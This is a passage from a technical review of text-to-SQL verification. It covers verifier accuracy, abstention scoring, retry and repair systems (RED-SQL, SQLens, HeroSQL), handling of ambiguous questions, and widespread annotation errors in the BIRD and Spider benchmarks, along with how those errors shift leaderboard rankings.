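| Direct critique | 77.5% | 6.2% | 1 | 8 | 1,288 |
| Round trip | 65.8% | 15.8% | 2 | 41 | 9,839 |
| Synthetic execution | 59.5% | 16.9% | 2 | 51 | 16,949 |
| All three must accept | 36.4% | 32.6% | 5 | | |

The 64% error detection rate in the abstract comes from the table's last row. That setup also rejects about a third of correct queries, and running the three verifiers one after another takes about 100 seconds. The best single verifier accepts six in ten wrong queries.

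The errors of the round trip and the synthetic test are nearly independent. Wrong queries passed both checks 40.2% of the time, compared with the 39% expected if the errors were fully independent. The direct critique adds less because it tends to pass the same wrong queries as the other two.

Alrashed and colleagues also read 40 queries by hand to see what the two tests get wrong. The wrong queries that pass both tests mostly return the wrong columns or have a filter that is too loose, such as an `OR` in place of an `AND`. Wrong output columns were also the largest group of semantic errors in Shen and colleagues' count, so the tests are weak on the most common of the errors they are meant to catch. The correct queries that fail often compute the answer differently from the benchmark's reference query, for example by using `MAX()` where the reference sorts the rows and keeps the first.

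### A thousand BIRD queries

On BIRD, 41.26% of the generated queries were wrong, or about 413 wrong and 587 right per 1,000. Applying the verifiers' BIRD rates to those 1,000 queries gives the following breakdown.

| Verifier | Wrong queries flagged (of 413) | Right queries flagged (of 587) | Share of flagged queries that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 104 | 73 | 59% |
| Round trip | 150 | 144 | 51% |
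| Synthetic execution | 179 | 168 | 52% |

A query that the synthetic test rejects is only slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Of the 653 queries it accepts, 64% are right, compared with 59% of all 1,000.

The figure of 168 is uncertain. The false rejection rate pools generated queries that match the reference query with the reference queries themselves, but a live system checks only generated queries. Some reference queries are also faulty, and correctly rejecting them counts as a false rejection, which inflates the rate. After checking rejected reference queries by hand, Alrashed and colleagues estimate that the synthetic test rejects only about 4% of truly correct queries across the three benchmarks.

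That estimate looks optimistic. Their results on declining to answer cover only generated queries, and imply that the test refused about 21% of those the benchmark counts as right. For both that percentage and the estimate to hold, roughly four in five of these refused queries would have to be wrong.

### Declining to answer

After a rejection, a system can retry or tell the user that it has no reliable answer. Alrashed and colleagues tested the second option by returning a result only if the verifier accepted the query. Here are the outcomes per 1,000 questions across the three benchmarks.

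| Verifier | Answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 730 | 270 | 73.0% |
| Direct critique | 895 | 684 | 211 | 76.4% |
| Synthetic execution | 722 | 574 | 148 | 79.5% |
| All three must accept | 592 | 492 | 100 | 83.1% |

The strictest setup keeps 170 wrong answers from users and withholds 238 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Alrashed and colleagues use a score from an earlier benchmark, TrustSQL:

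U = (right answers − X · wrong answers) / all questions,

where X is the cost of a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one, and declining scores 0. With X = 1, the score is 0.459 without a verifier and 0.392 with all three, so it is better to answer everything. With X = 2, the scores are 0.189 and 0.292. The two setups break even at X = 1.4.

By the same numbers, if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about five times the credit for a right one, even the strictest setup scores below zero, and a system that declines every question does better. A finance department that acts on the answers might well need a penalty that high.

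A system can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. Richardson combined the judgements of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose errors overlap only partly, and reached an AUROC of 0.82. With a threshold on the combined score, the system answered 27% of the questions with an error rate of 24%, whereas GPT-4o-mini's queries were wrong 55% of the time. No threshold on agreement among repeated samples, a common and cheaper signal, met any low error target, because a model often repeats the same wrong query.

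A company can also train a verifier on its own past questions. Richardson's trained verifiers reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 on databases they had seen in training and about 0.66 on new ones. *TraceSQL* (Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier on 67 features of the question and the query, such as whether the question is ambiguous and whether the grouping matches the request. On databases not used in training, it reached an AUROC of 0.645, compared with 0.583 for an earlier seven-billion-parameter verifier. Its features come from GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so even strong models provide a rather weak signal here.

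### Retrying after a rejection

*A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* describes a verifier that can trigger a retry. After a query runs, GPT-4.1-mini receives the question, the query, the column names and the first few rows of the result. Its instructions are to accept anything plausible, including an empty result if the filters are strict, and to reject only clear contradictions. After a rejection, the system adds the verifier's explanation to the history of failed attempts, and the main model writes a new query.

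The lenient instructions make sense given the numbers above. Suppose a system sends back the 347 queries that the synthetic test flags on BIRD. If the retry fixes 20% of the wrong ones, which is close to the rates in Shen and colleagues' trial, it corrects 36 queries. If it also breaks 8% of the right ones, it loses 13, and accuracy rises by 2.2 points. The gain disappears once the retry breaks 21% of the right queries, which a model may easily do when the prompt insists that a correct query is wrong.

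Plain model review has produced poor results. In Richardson's test, GPT-4o-mini reviewed and revised its own queries once, and accuracy rose from 45.1% to 46.8%. The model then gave 99% of the revised queries a confidence of at least 0.9, though more than half were wrong. *Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a prompt-based verifier that triggered retries on BIRD. Accuracy fell from 51.4% to 49.1% with GPT-4o and from 59.9% to 57.9% with Alibaba's Qwen-Plus.

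Three systems replace that verifier with more specific signals.

RED-SQL, by Ren and colleagues, runs 13 rule checks against the full database and repairs queries in two rounds. The first round sends every query back with its result, the rules it broke and a generated description of each relevant column. The second sends back only the queries that still break a rule or fail to run. To measure the effect of each kind of information, Ren and colleagues repaired queries from PURPLE, which also uses GPT-3.5, with one kind at a time. The query's result alone added 2.7 points on BIRD, and the rule report alone added 6.0. On Spider, all the information together added at most 0.8 points to any of six systems.

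*SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) combines 14 signals that a query may be wrong. Nine come from the database, such as a filter that matches no rows or a join through more tables than the query needs. The other five come from one model call that compares the query with the question. No signal is reliable alone, so the method estimates each one's reliability from how often the signals agree, which doesn't require reference queries. The model then repairs one error at a time, starting with the most serious, and picks whichever of the original and revised queries fits the question better.

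An example from Gong and colleagues shows why the order and repetition matter. A BIRD question asks how many women opened accounts at the Jesenik branch. The query searches for `jesenik` and `Female`, where the database has `Jesenik` and `F`, and returns 0. With both values corrected, it returns 23, which looks plausible, but the correct answer is 26. The query also wrongly joins client numbers to account numbers, and the join still returns rows because the two columns share enough values.

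HeroSQL, by Qiu and colleagues, is a trained verifier that breaks the query into the steps a database would follow, such as filter, join and total, and uses a neural network to compare those steps with the question. Its training data includes correct queries that a program has altered to introduce an error in a known place, so the network can learn to identify which step is wrong as well as whether the query is wrong. The retry prompt then names the suspect step.

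| Checker | Source of the first queries | Repair model | BIRD before | BIRD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED-SQL | PURPLE | GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 64.0% |
| RED-SQL | SuperSQL | GPT-3.5 | 58.5% | 63.6% |
| SQLens | plain prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| SQLens | MAC-SQL | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 64.0% |
| SQLens | CHESS | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.9% | 69.7% |
| HeroSQL | plain prompt | GPT-4o | 51.4% | 53.2% |
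| HeroSQL | plain prompt | Qwen-Plus | 59.9% | 61.5% |

The rows come from different studies with different models, so they can't be used to rank the three systems. RED-SQL's large gains have some outside support, since Lee and Kim, using another repair model, got nearly the 5.8-point gain that Ren and colleagues measured on DAIL-SQL's queries. The SQLens abstract reports gains of up to 20%, but that figure comes from DIN-SQL's queries, only 39.5% of which were right before correction. One signal, which looks for abnormal results, caught over a third of DIN-SQL's errors, and nearly every query it flagged was wrong.

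SQLens also breaks few correct queries. On the queries from the plain prompt, it fixed 66 and broke 16, while a review without any signals fixed 22 and broke 21. But its detection isn't much better than Google's. It found 49% of the wrong queries, and 42% of the queries it flagged were actually correct. The detailed error report and the final choice between two versions probably help as much as the verdict. They also take time, and Gong and colleagues recommend using SQLens to check queries offline rather than while a user waits.

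HeroSQL's gains amount to 27 of 1,534 questions with GPT-4o and 24 with Qwen-Plus. They come from using a verifier, with an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.63 on BIRD, instead of a prompt that made both models worse.

### Questions with more than one right answer

Some questions are too ambiguous for even a perfect verifier to determine whether a query answers them. Suppose that on 5 December the manager asks, "How many orders came from Texas last month?" If "last month" means November, the answer is 4. If it means the past thirty days, the answer is 3, because order 101, from 3 November, is excluded.

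Reading the question doesn't help a verifier when the wording is ambiguous. Two managers can ask a question in the same words and mean different periods, so any verifier gives the same query the same verdict for both and is wrong for one of them. A stronger model has the same problem, because the missing fact is something the manager knows or a company document states.

*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) defines ambiguity by the set of queries that correctly answer a question, given a database and background knowledge. Two queries count as one if they always return the same result. The question is ambiguous if the set has two or more members and unanswerable if it has none. A verifier can at best confirm that a query belongs to the set, but can't tell which member the user wants.

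Questions put to a database can be ambiguous or unanswerable, as these examples from a university database show. "List recent courses" leaves the time period unspecified. "Professors and students in engineering" could mean all professors or only those in engineering. The answer to "What are my courses?" depends on who asks. A request for the engineering department's administrative staff is unanswerable because the database has no staff table.

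ABISS tests whether a model asks for clarification before it answers. Three large open models wrote questions on BIRD and Spider databases, and automatic checks kept only the ambiguous ones whose two readings gave different results. The tested model can write a query, ask the user for clarification up to three times, or explain why it can't answer. Other models play the user, and they are given the intended meaning but reveal it only if the tested model's question is relevant.

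Sullutrone and colleagues tested nine open models and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models classified about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable. The next table gives average accuracy on the ambiguous questions. For the first three rows, the prompt named the kind of problem each question had.

| Condition | BIRD databases | Spider databases |
|---|---|---|
| The model must answer at once | 20.3% | 24.8% |
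| The model may ask the user | 64.6% | 78.9% |
| The model gets the intended meaning in advance | 72.4% | 84.6% |
| The model may ask, but must classify the question itself | 53.7% | 68.0% |

Each ambiguous question appears twice, once for each reading, so a model that answers without asking which is meant can't get more than half right. After a relevant reply from the user, accuracy was only two or three points lower than for a model given the meaning from the start. Most of the loss came from conversations in which the model never asked for clarification. When a model had classified an ambiguous question as answerable, it asked in only 15% of conversations, compared with 80% on the same questions when the prompt gave the correct category. Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, the two best at classifying, asked in 0.8% and 3.0%.

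Models that answer without asking for clarification also tend to choose the same reading. Where at least five of the ten models leaned towards one reading, 94% of them leaned the same way. This makes voting among several candidate queries, and using judges from different companies, less reliable, because their agreement may only reflect a shared default.

The simulated user is more helpful than many real ones because it never gives a vague or mistaken reply. Two experts judged only 83.1% of the sampled reference queries correct, so the absolute scores are rough. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable because every model faced the same questions.

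### Checks that contain business definitions

Asking the user to clarify takes their time, and they may not know the answer either. In *Text to SQL*, the database consultant Pinal Dave (2026) writes that "revenue" can be gross or net, before or after refunds, and can be counted from the order, the shipment or the payment. Finance and sales may each use their own definition in their daily work. He watched three companies give text-to-SQL to their business users and drop it within months because nobody could tell which answers to trust. The companies that got value from it had first agreed on one written definition for each metric and given the tool access only to those definitions.

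Such definitions give a check something new to compare the query with, and Richardson's results suggest that this helps. Showing the GPT-4o-mini judge the schema as well as the question and query left its AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.69. Adding BIRD's hints, which explain terms and codes, raised it to 0.72.

Morris Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, built an agent called QueryProof on a semantic layer, a file that defines each of a company's metrics and the filters it requires. Fixed rules, not the model, decide how to respond:

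1. The agent refuses forbidden requests, such as deleting data.
2. It declines if the data doesn't cover the period, or if the question mentions something that no metric or column matches.
3. It asks for clarification if a phrase matches two metrics. "Gross revenue" matches one and passes, while "revenue" matches two.
4. Otherwise a small model with seven billion parameters writes the query.
5. Before execution, the agent checks for unknown or retired columns and for joins that the semantic layer forbids. Afterwards it checks that the query applied the metric's required filters and the right period, and that the result isn't empty or impossible.

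Lee also tried letting the model choose between two matching metrics. The model avoided a few needless clarifications but gave four times as many wrong answers to ambiguous questions.

The query checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct. However, 14 of the 86 answers that passed in one set of development questions were wrong, as were 8 of the 24 that passed in another.

On 80 test tasks, the agent gave 37 answers, of which 13 (35%) were wrong. A 32-billion-parameter model that wrote queries directly got 75% of its answers wrong. The agent's 13 errors were all answers to questions that needed clarification or had no answer in the data. Its 24 answers to answerable questions were all right, but it declined 12 others that it could have answered. On ordinary questions, both systems responded correctly half the time, so the agent's entire advantage came from the other questions.

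The direct model had no access to the semantic layer, so the comparison favors the agent. Lee wrote the data, the rules and the test, and the 80 tasks come from only ten templates. When Lee treats each template as one observation, the agent's lead is within the margin of error.

Rules like these also work only for words that somebody has listed. Before the test, Lee found five phrases in the agent's dictionary that matched all 16 ambiguous test questions and none of the development questions, so they could only have come from the test. After Lee removed them, the agent handled 4 of the 16 correctly.

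## When the benchmark's own answer is wrong

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from comparing the result of a model's query with the result of a reference query. People wrote the reference queries, so these can contain mistakes too. When a reference is wrong, a correct query can count as a failure and a wrong one as a success, so the measured gain from a retry may differ from the real gain.

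### Faults in half of the questions

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked two benchmarks. BIRD Mini-Dev is a set of 500 BIRD development questions, two of them duplicates. Spider 2.0-Snow is a much harder successor to Spider that runs on Snowflake. Its makers have published reference queries for only 121 of its 547 questions. Jin and Zhu count a question as faulty if it has at least one of four problems:

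- The query doesn't do what the question asks. One Spider 2.0-Snow question wants the weather within 5 km of a point, and the reference query gives Snowflake the latitude and longitude in the wrong order.
- The query misreads the data or the schema. In one BIRD database an event can have several budget rows, and three reference queries fail to add them up.
- The query or the hint gets a fact about the subject wrong. In Formula 1, the status "+1 Lap" means that a driver finished one lap behind the leader, but five BIRD queries leave such drivers out of the finishers.
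- The question has several reasonable readings with different results, or leaves the form of the output unclear. Seven Spider 2.0-Snow questions accept an answer only if the query strips out quotation marks, and the wording gives no hint of this.

To find the faults, the researchers built an agent on OpenAI's o3 model. It reads the question, the hint, the reference query and the schema, then runs small test queries on the database, using each result to choose the next test. After at most 30 rounds it writes a report. Two of the researchers independently checked every report of a fault by running their own queries and looking up facts, and the whole team discussed their disagreements. The researchers then looked for the same mistakes in other questions on the same database, and added the faults already reported by Arcwise, a company whose SQL experts had audited Mini-Dev by hand.

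| | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Questions checked | 498 | 121 |
| Agent alleged a fault | 274 | 79 |
| Researchers confirmed it | 228 | 70 |
| Faulty questions after all steps | 263 (52.8%) | 76 (62.8%) |
| Query doesn't do what the question asks | 77 | 37 |
| Query misreads data or schema | 152 | 44 |
| Wrong fact about the subject | 28 | 9 |
| Ambiguous question or output | 78 | 18 |
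| Agent's cost per question | $0.44 | $1.11 |

A question can have several problems, so the four types add up to more than the total.

The reviewers read the agent's argument before judging each question, which may have biased them towards agreeing, although they rejected 46 of its 274 allegations on BIRD. The count could also be too low, because nobody systematically reread the questions the agent had passed. The agent found 138 of the 161 faults on Arcwise's list, or 86%. If it found the same share of all faults, Mini-Dev has about 266, only three more than the team's total. The true number is probably a bit higher, because both the agent and the experts are likely to miss subtle faults.

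Yang, Wang and colleagues reached nearly the same figure with a different method. In *Automated Validating and Fixing of Text-to-SQL Translation with Execution Consistency* (2025), four senior students reviewed every question in BIRD's development set and found 768 of the 1,534 reference queries wrong (50.1%). They also found 810 of the 2,147 in Spider's test set wrong (37.7%).

A faulty question doesn't always produce a wrong verdict. One BIRD question asks about enrollment in grades 1 through 12, but its hint wrongly equates this with "K-12", which includes kindergarten. A model that follows the hint will still match the reference query, which makes the same mistake.

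### The benchmark makers' corrections

In September 2023, the BIRD team announced that it had checked every question in the development set and fixed all the errors it found, and GPT-4's score rose from 46.35% to 49.15%. Mini-Dev came out the following year with the faults described above. According to BIRD (2025), the team made "significant updates" to Mini-Dev in July 2025, but Jin and Zhu audited the first version.

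In November 2025 the BIRD team released a revision of the whole development set. According to BIRD (2025), five PhD researchers reviewed every question with help from engineers and master's students, and Arcwise contributed suggestions. The reviewers rewrote questions, hints and queries, but the announcement doesn't give the number of changes. The Spider 2.0 team also updated its reference queries in October 2025, two months after the version that Jin and Zhu used. Both updates came before the January 2026 paper, so neither was a response to it.

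The BIRD team disagrees with part of the paper's definition. It calls ambiguity "an inherent feature of natural language" and plans a setting in which models can ask for clarification. On that view, an ambiguous question is a realistic test rather than a fault. Even without the 78 ambiguous questions, at least 185 of the questions in Mini-Dev, or 37%, would still be faulty.

### Sixteen systems, scored again

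To measure the effect on scores, Jin and Zhu drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. They changed 41 reference queries, 19 question texts and 17 hints. They then ran 16 open-source systems from BIRD's leaderboard on the original and corrected versions.

Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected questions and four scored lower. CHESS had the largest relative gain, 31%, going from 62 correct answers to 81 and from seventh place to a tie for first. SFT CodeS-15B had the largest relative loss, 7%, going from 56 correct answers to 52. MAC-SQL climbed nine places to fifth, while OpenSearch-SQL dropped nine, from second to eleventh. GSR also dropped nine places, even though its score rose by 3%, because most of the others gained far more.

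With 100 questions, each answer is worth one point, so some of this movement is luck. CHESS gained a net 22 answers on the corrected questions but only 19 overall, so it must have lost a net three on the uncorrected ones, probably because its model wrote different queries the second time. The correlation between the rankings before and after correction was 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only 16 systems, that is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The old ranking was a poor guide to the new one, though it may have had some predictive value.

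Yang and colleagues also rescored six systems after their corrections, and all six scores fell, by 5.6 to 23.9 points. Many of Spider's reference queries contain the same error. For example, when a question asks for each aircraft and its number of flights, the reference query joins the two tables in a way that drops any aircraft with no flights. Systems that learn from Spider's training examples reproduce this error, which counted as correct under the old references. Correcting this error alone reversed 103 verdicts on RESDSQL's queries.

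On BIRD, Yang and colleagues tested only CodeS models, the same family that fell in Jin and Zhu's test. Both results fit the idea that systems trained on a benchmark's examples learn its mistakes. Yang and colleagues found mistakes in 272 of the 500 BIRD training examples they sampled. A general-purpose model with a good prompt has less opportunity to learn these mistakes.

### Errors in both directions

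In two of Jin and Zhu's 100 questions, the annotators had left `DISTINCT` out of a count, so the reference queries counted duplicates. CHESS included `DISTINCT` and was marked wrong on both questions, while SFT CodeS-15B made the same mistake as the annotators and was marked correct. Correcting the reference queries reversed all four verdicts.

A faulty reference query can also go unnoticed because it happens to return the right answer on the data being tested. A BIRD question discussed by Alrashed and colleagues asks how many cities there are in Orange County, Virginia. The reference query uses `COUNT(city)`, which counts rows, while the generated query used `COUNT(DISTINCT city)`, which counts different cities. Every city in Orange County appears once, so the two queries agree. Loudoun County has 36 rows but only 16 different cities, so the same reference query would return 36 there, and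 the correct answer of 16 would be marked wrong.

| County in the question | Model writes `COUNT(city)` | Model writes `COUNT(DISTINCT city)` |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | wrong query, marked right | right query, marked right |
| Loudoun | wrong query, marked right | right query, marked wrong |

Alrashed and colleagues argue that `COUNT(city)` should not pass just because it gives the correct number for Orange County. By that standard, a query that printed the right number without reading the table would also pass.

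They found this example while auditing reference queries that one of their verifiers had rejected. This verifier runs queries on small invented tables, and it rejected 1,067 reference queries across BIRD, Spider and KaggleDBQA. The researchers sorted these into six groups, by benchmark and by whether the verifier had accepted the model-generated query for the same question, and read 15 from each group. The reference query was faulty in 43 of the 45 cases where the verifier had accepted the generated query, and in 20 of the 45 where it had rejected both.

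Scaling up these 90 readings gives an estimate of 674 faulty references, with a 99% interval of 359 to 910. The interval is wide because each group's estimate rests on 15 queries. The estimate covers only references that the verifier rejected, so the benchmarks' full total is probably higher. For BIRD alone the estimate is 349, or 23% of the development set. Since this is a partial count, it is consistent with the other audits' figure of about half.

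The hand check can't support the claim in the paper's abstract that over two-thirds of "generator failures" come from flawed benchmark labels. It found faults in 63 of 90 references, but all 90 already looked suspicious, and some of the matching generated queries had been marked correct.

Shen and colleagues found unreliable verdicts for 1,905 of 12,340 queries (15.4%) while sorting the errors of their four systems. Faulty reference answers caused 52.1% of these, and nearly all the others involved questions that left the output unclear, such as whether to list every row that ties for first place. The 15.4% share is much lower than half because they examined only queries that the benchmark had marked wrong, not those that passed by repeating an annotator's mistake.

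Their counts also suggest that faulty references account for a larger share of failures as models improve. With GPT-3.5, MAC-SQL made 786 errors of its own on BIRD, and faulty references caused another 176 queries to be marked wrong. With GPT-4o, the counts were 448 and 179. Every query marked wrong has at least one error, so faulty references account for at least 18% of the failures with GPT-3.5 and at least 28% with GPT-4o.

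### Databases that tell two queries apart

*Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (2020) introduced test-suite accuracy to make coincidental matches rarer, and its verdicts were right on all 100 model-written queries that the researchers checked by hand. But random rows often miss the case that matters, such as a repeated city or an empty cell. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *ParSEval*, generate the rows deliberately:

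1. The program turns a query into a plan, which is a list of steps such as join, filter and count.
2. For each step, it lists the situations that the test data should contain. A join needs a row with a partner and a row without one. A filter needs a row that passes and a row that fails. A count needs a missing value.
3. It writes these situations as logical conditions and gives them to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all the conditions at once. The values become a small database.
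4. It runs the reference query and the model's query on each database. If the results differ, that database is a counterexample, and a person can look at it to see why.

In an example from Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), the reference query counts the schools in a county with `COUNT(School)`, and a model writes `COUNT(CDSCode)`, which counts school codes. The counterexample has three schools, one without a name. SQL's `COUNT` skips missing values, so the reference query returns 2 and the model's query returns 3. The two queries are equivalent if the real database requires every school to have a name, and users can set ParSEval to assume this.

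No program can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they are equivalent. ParSEval can prove that two queries differ but can't generally prove that they are equivalent. According to its 2025 paper, ParSEval exposed more differing pairs than earlier test generators and ran 21 times faster.

The method still treats the reference as correct, even in the schools example, where the model's answer of 3 looks better. For Orange County, `COUNT(city)` and `COUNT(DISTINCT city)` would return different results on a generated database with a repeated city, and the correct query, which passes today, would fail. Better test data therefore helps only after someone has corrected the references.

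Coincidental matches seem to matter less than faulty references for comparing systems. Jin and Zhu added rows to the database for six of their 100 questions. One of the six asks for the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix, and its reference query sorted lap times as text. They added a lap of eleven minutes, which a text sort puts before a lap of two minutes. System rankings with and without such rows had a correlation of 0.95.

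### The measured gain from a retry

A retry loop leaves most queries unchanged. A faulty reference answer gives an unchanged query the same verdict before and after the loop, so the error cancels when the two scores are compared. In Lin and colleagues' test of GPT-5.4, the loop sent back an estimated 84 of 1,534 queries, so only those 84 verdicts can distort the measured gain of 31.

A query that the database refuses to run is certainly wrong, so the benchmark can misjudge only its retry. Suppose 35 of 84 retries are correct. If faulty references cause 7 of these to be marked wrong and 3 of the 49 wrong ones to be marked correct, the measured gain is 31 instead of 35. The error is noticeable, but much smaller than the shifts of up to 19 points in Jin and Zhu's absolute scores.

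The findings in the earlier sections differ in how much they depend on the references.

| Finding | What it compares | Likely effect of faulty references |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying on failure adds 1.8 to 4.9 points on BIRD | one model before and after, few queries changed | small, in either direction |
| Stronger models gain less from retries on BIRD | several such gains | small, unless the gains are close |
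| Several roles beat the retry by 11 questions on GPT-5.4 | two designs that change different queries | could reverse the order |
| Most wrong queries run without an error | an absolute count of wrong queries | overstates the number of silent errors |
| The synthetic-execution verifier accepts 59.5% of wrong queries | absolute rates | overstates the rate |

For the last row, Alrashed and colleagues estimate a corrected rate of about 41%, with an interval of 32.5% to 49.8%. A rough correction is possible for the row above it. GPT-5.4 had 594 answers marked wrong before the retry. Suppose 28% of those verdicts were the benchmark's fault, which is the minimum for GPT-4o. Then about 428 queries were really wrong, and the 84 sent back for a retry would be 20% of them instead of 14%, which is still a small share.

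Comparisons between different systems are riskier than before-and-after comparisons, even on identical questions. *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* found that plain prompts without worked examples outscored the leading prompting methods after BIRD's reference queries were corrected. A significance test such as McNemar's doesn't protect against this problem, because it accounts only for chance, and a faulty reference favors the same kind of query every time.

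A before-and-after comparison can be biased too, in four situations.

A faulty reference answer can distort the measured value of a repair step that rewrites queries that ran. If a reviewer adds a missing `DISTINCT` to a query about Loudoun County, a wrong query that was marked right becomes a right query that is marked wrong, and the study counts a mis-repair. Studies of verifiers and blanket rewriting may therefore understate their value. Faulty references can also make repair look better than it is. In Shen and colleagues' five-way trial, the number of queries marked wrong against a faulty reference fell from 176 to 173 after the retry on failure, and to 160 after the rewrite with results and values. Most of those queries had presumably come to match the faulty reference. Shen and colleagues left such questions out of their totals, but a study that kept them would have credited the retry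 with about 3 extra repairs and the rewrite with about 16.

Askari and colleagues compiled their repair checklist from mistakes on BIRD's training questions, about half of which have faulty references, so some of the gain from such a checklist may come from imitating the annotators. The error detector in the same test was meant to be perfect, sending back "only the wrong queries". But the references determined which queries counted as wrong, so it must have sent back some correct ones too.

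A loop that treats an empty result as a failure can lower a model's score when the benchmark's reference query is wrong. Suppose the reference searches for a misspelt name and returns nothing. A model's query that also returns nothing matches it, but the loop sends the query back, the model finds the right rows, and the answer no longer matches. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that includes a version of execution accuracy that ignores empty results for this kind of reason.

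A modest number of faulty reference queries could create or erase HeroSQL's gains of 24 and 27 questions, or the 0.78 points gained by having GPT-5.4 review its own queries. The gain from ordinary retries is more reliable because it recurs across many models and also appears on the astronomy database, which has its own reference queries.

Nobody appears to have measured the gain from retrying on both the old and the revised versions of BIRD's development set. A research team could rescore its saved queries without calling a model where the revision changed only the reference query, but it would have to run the model again where the question or the hint changed.
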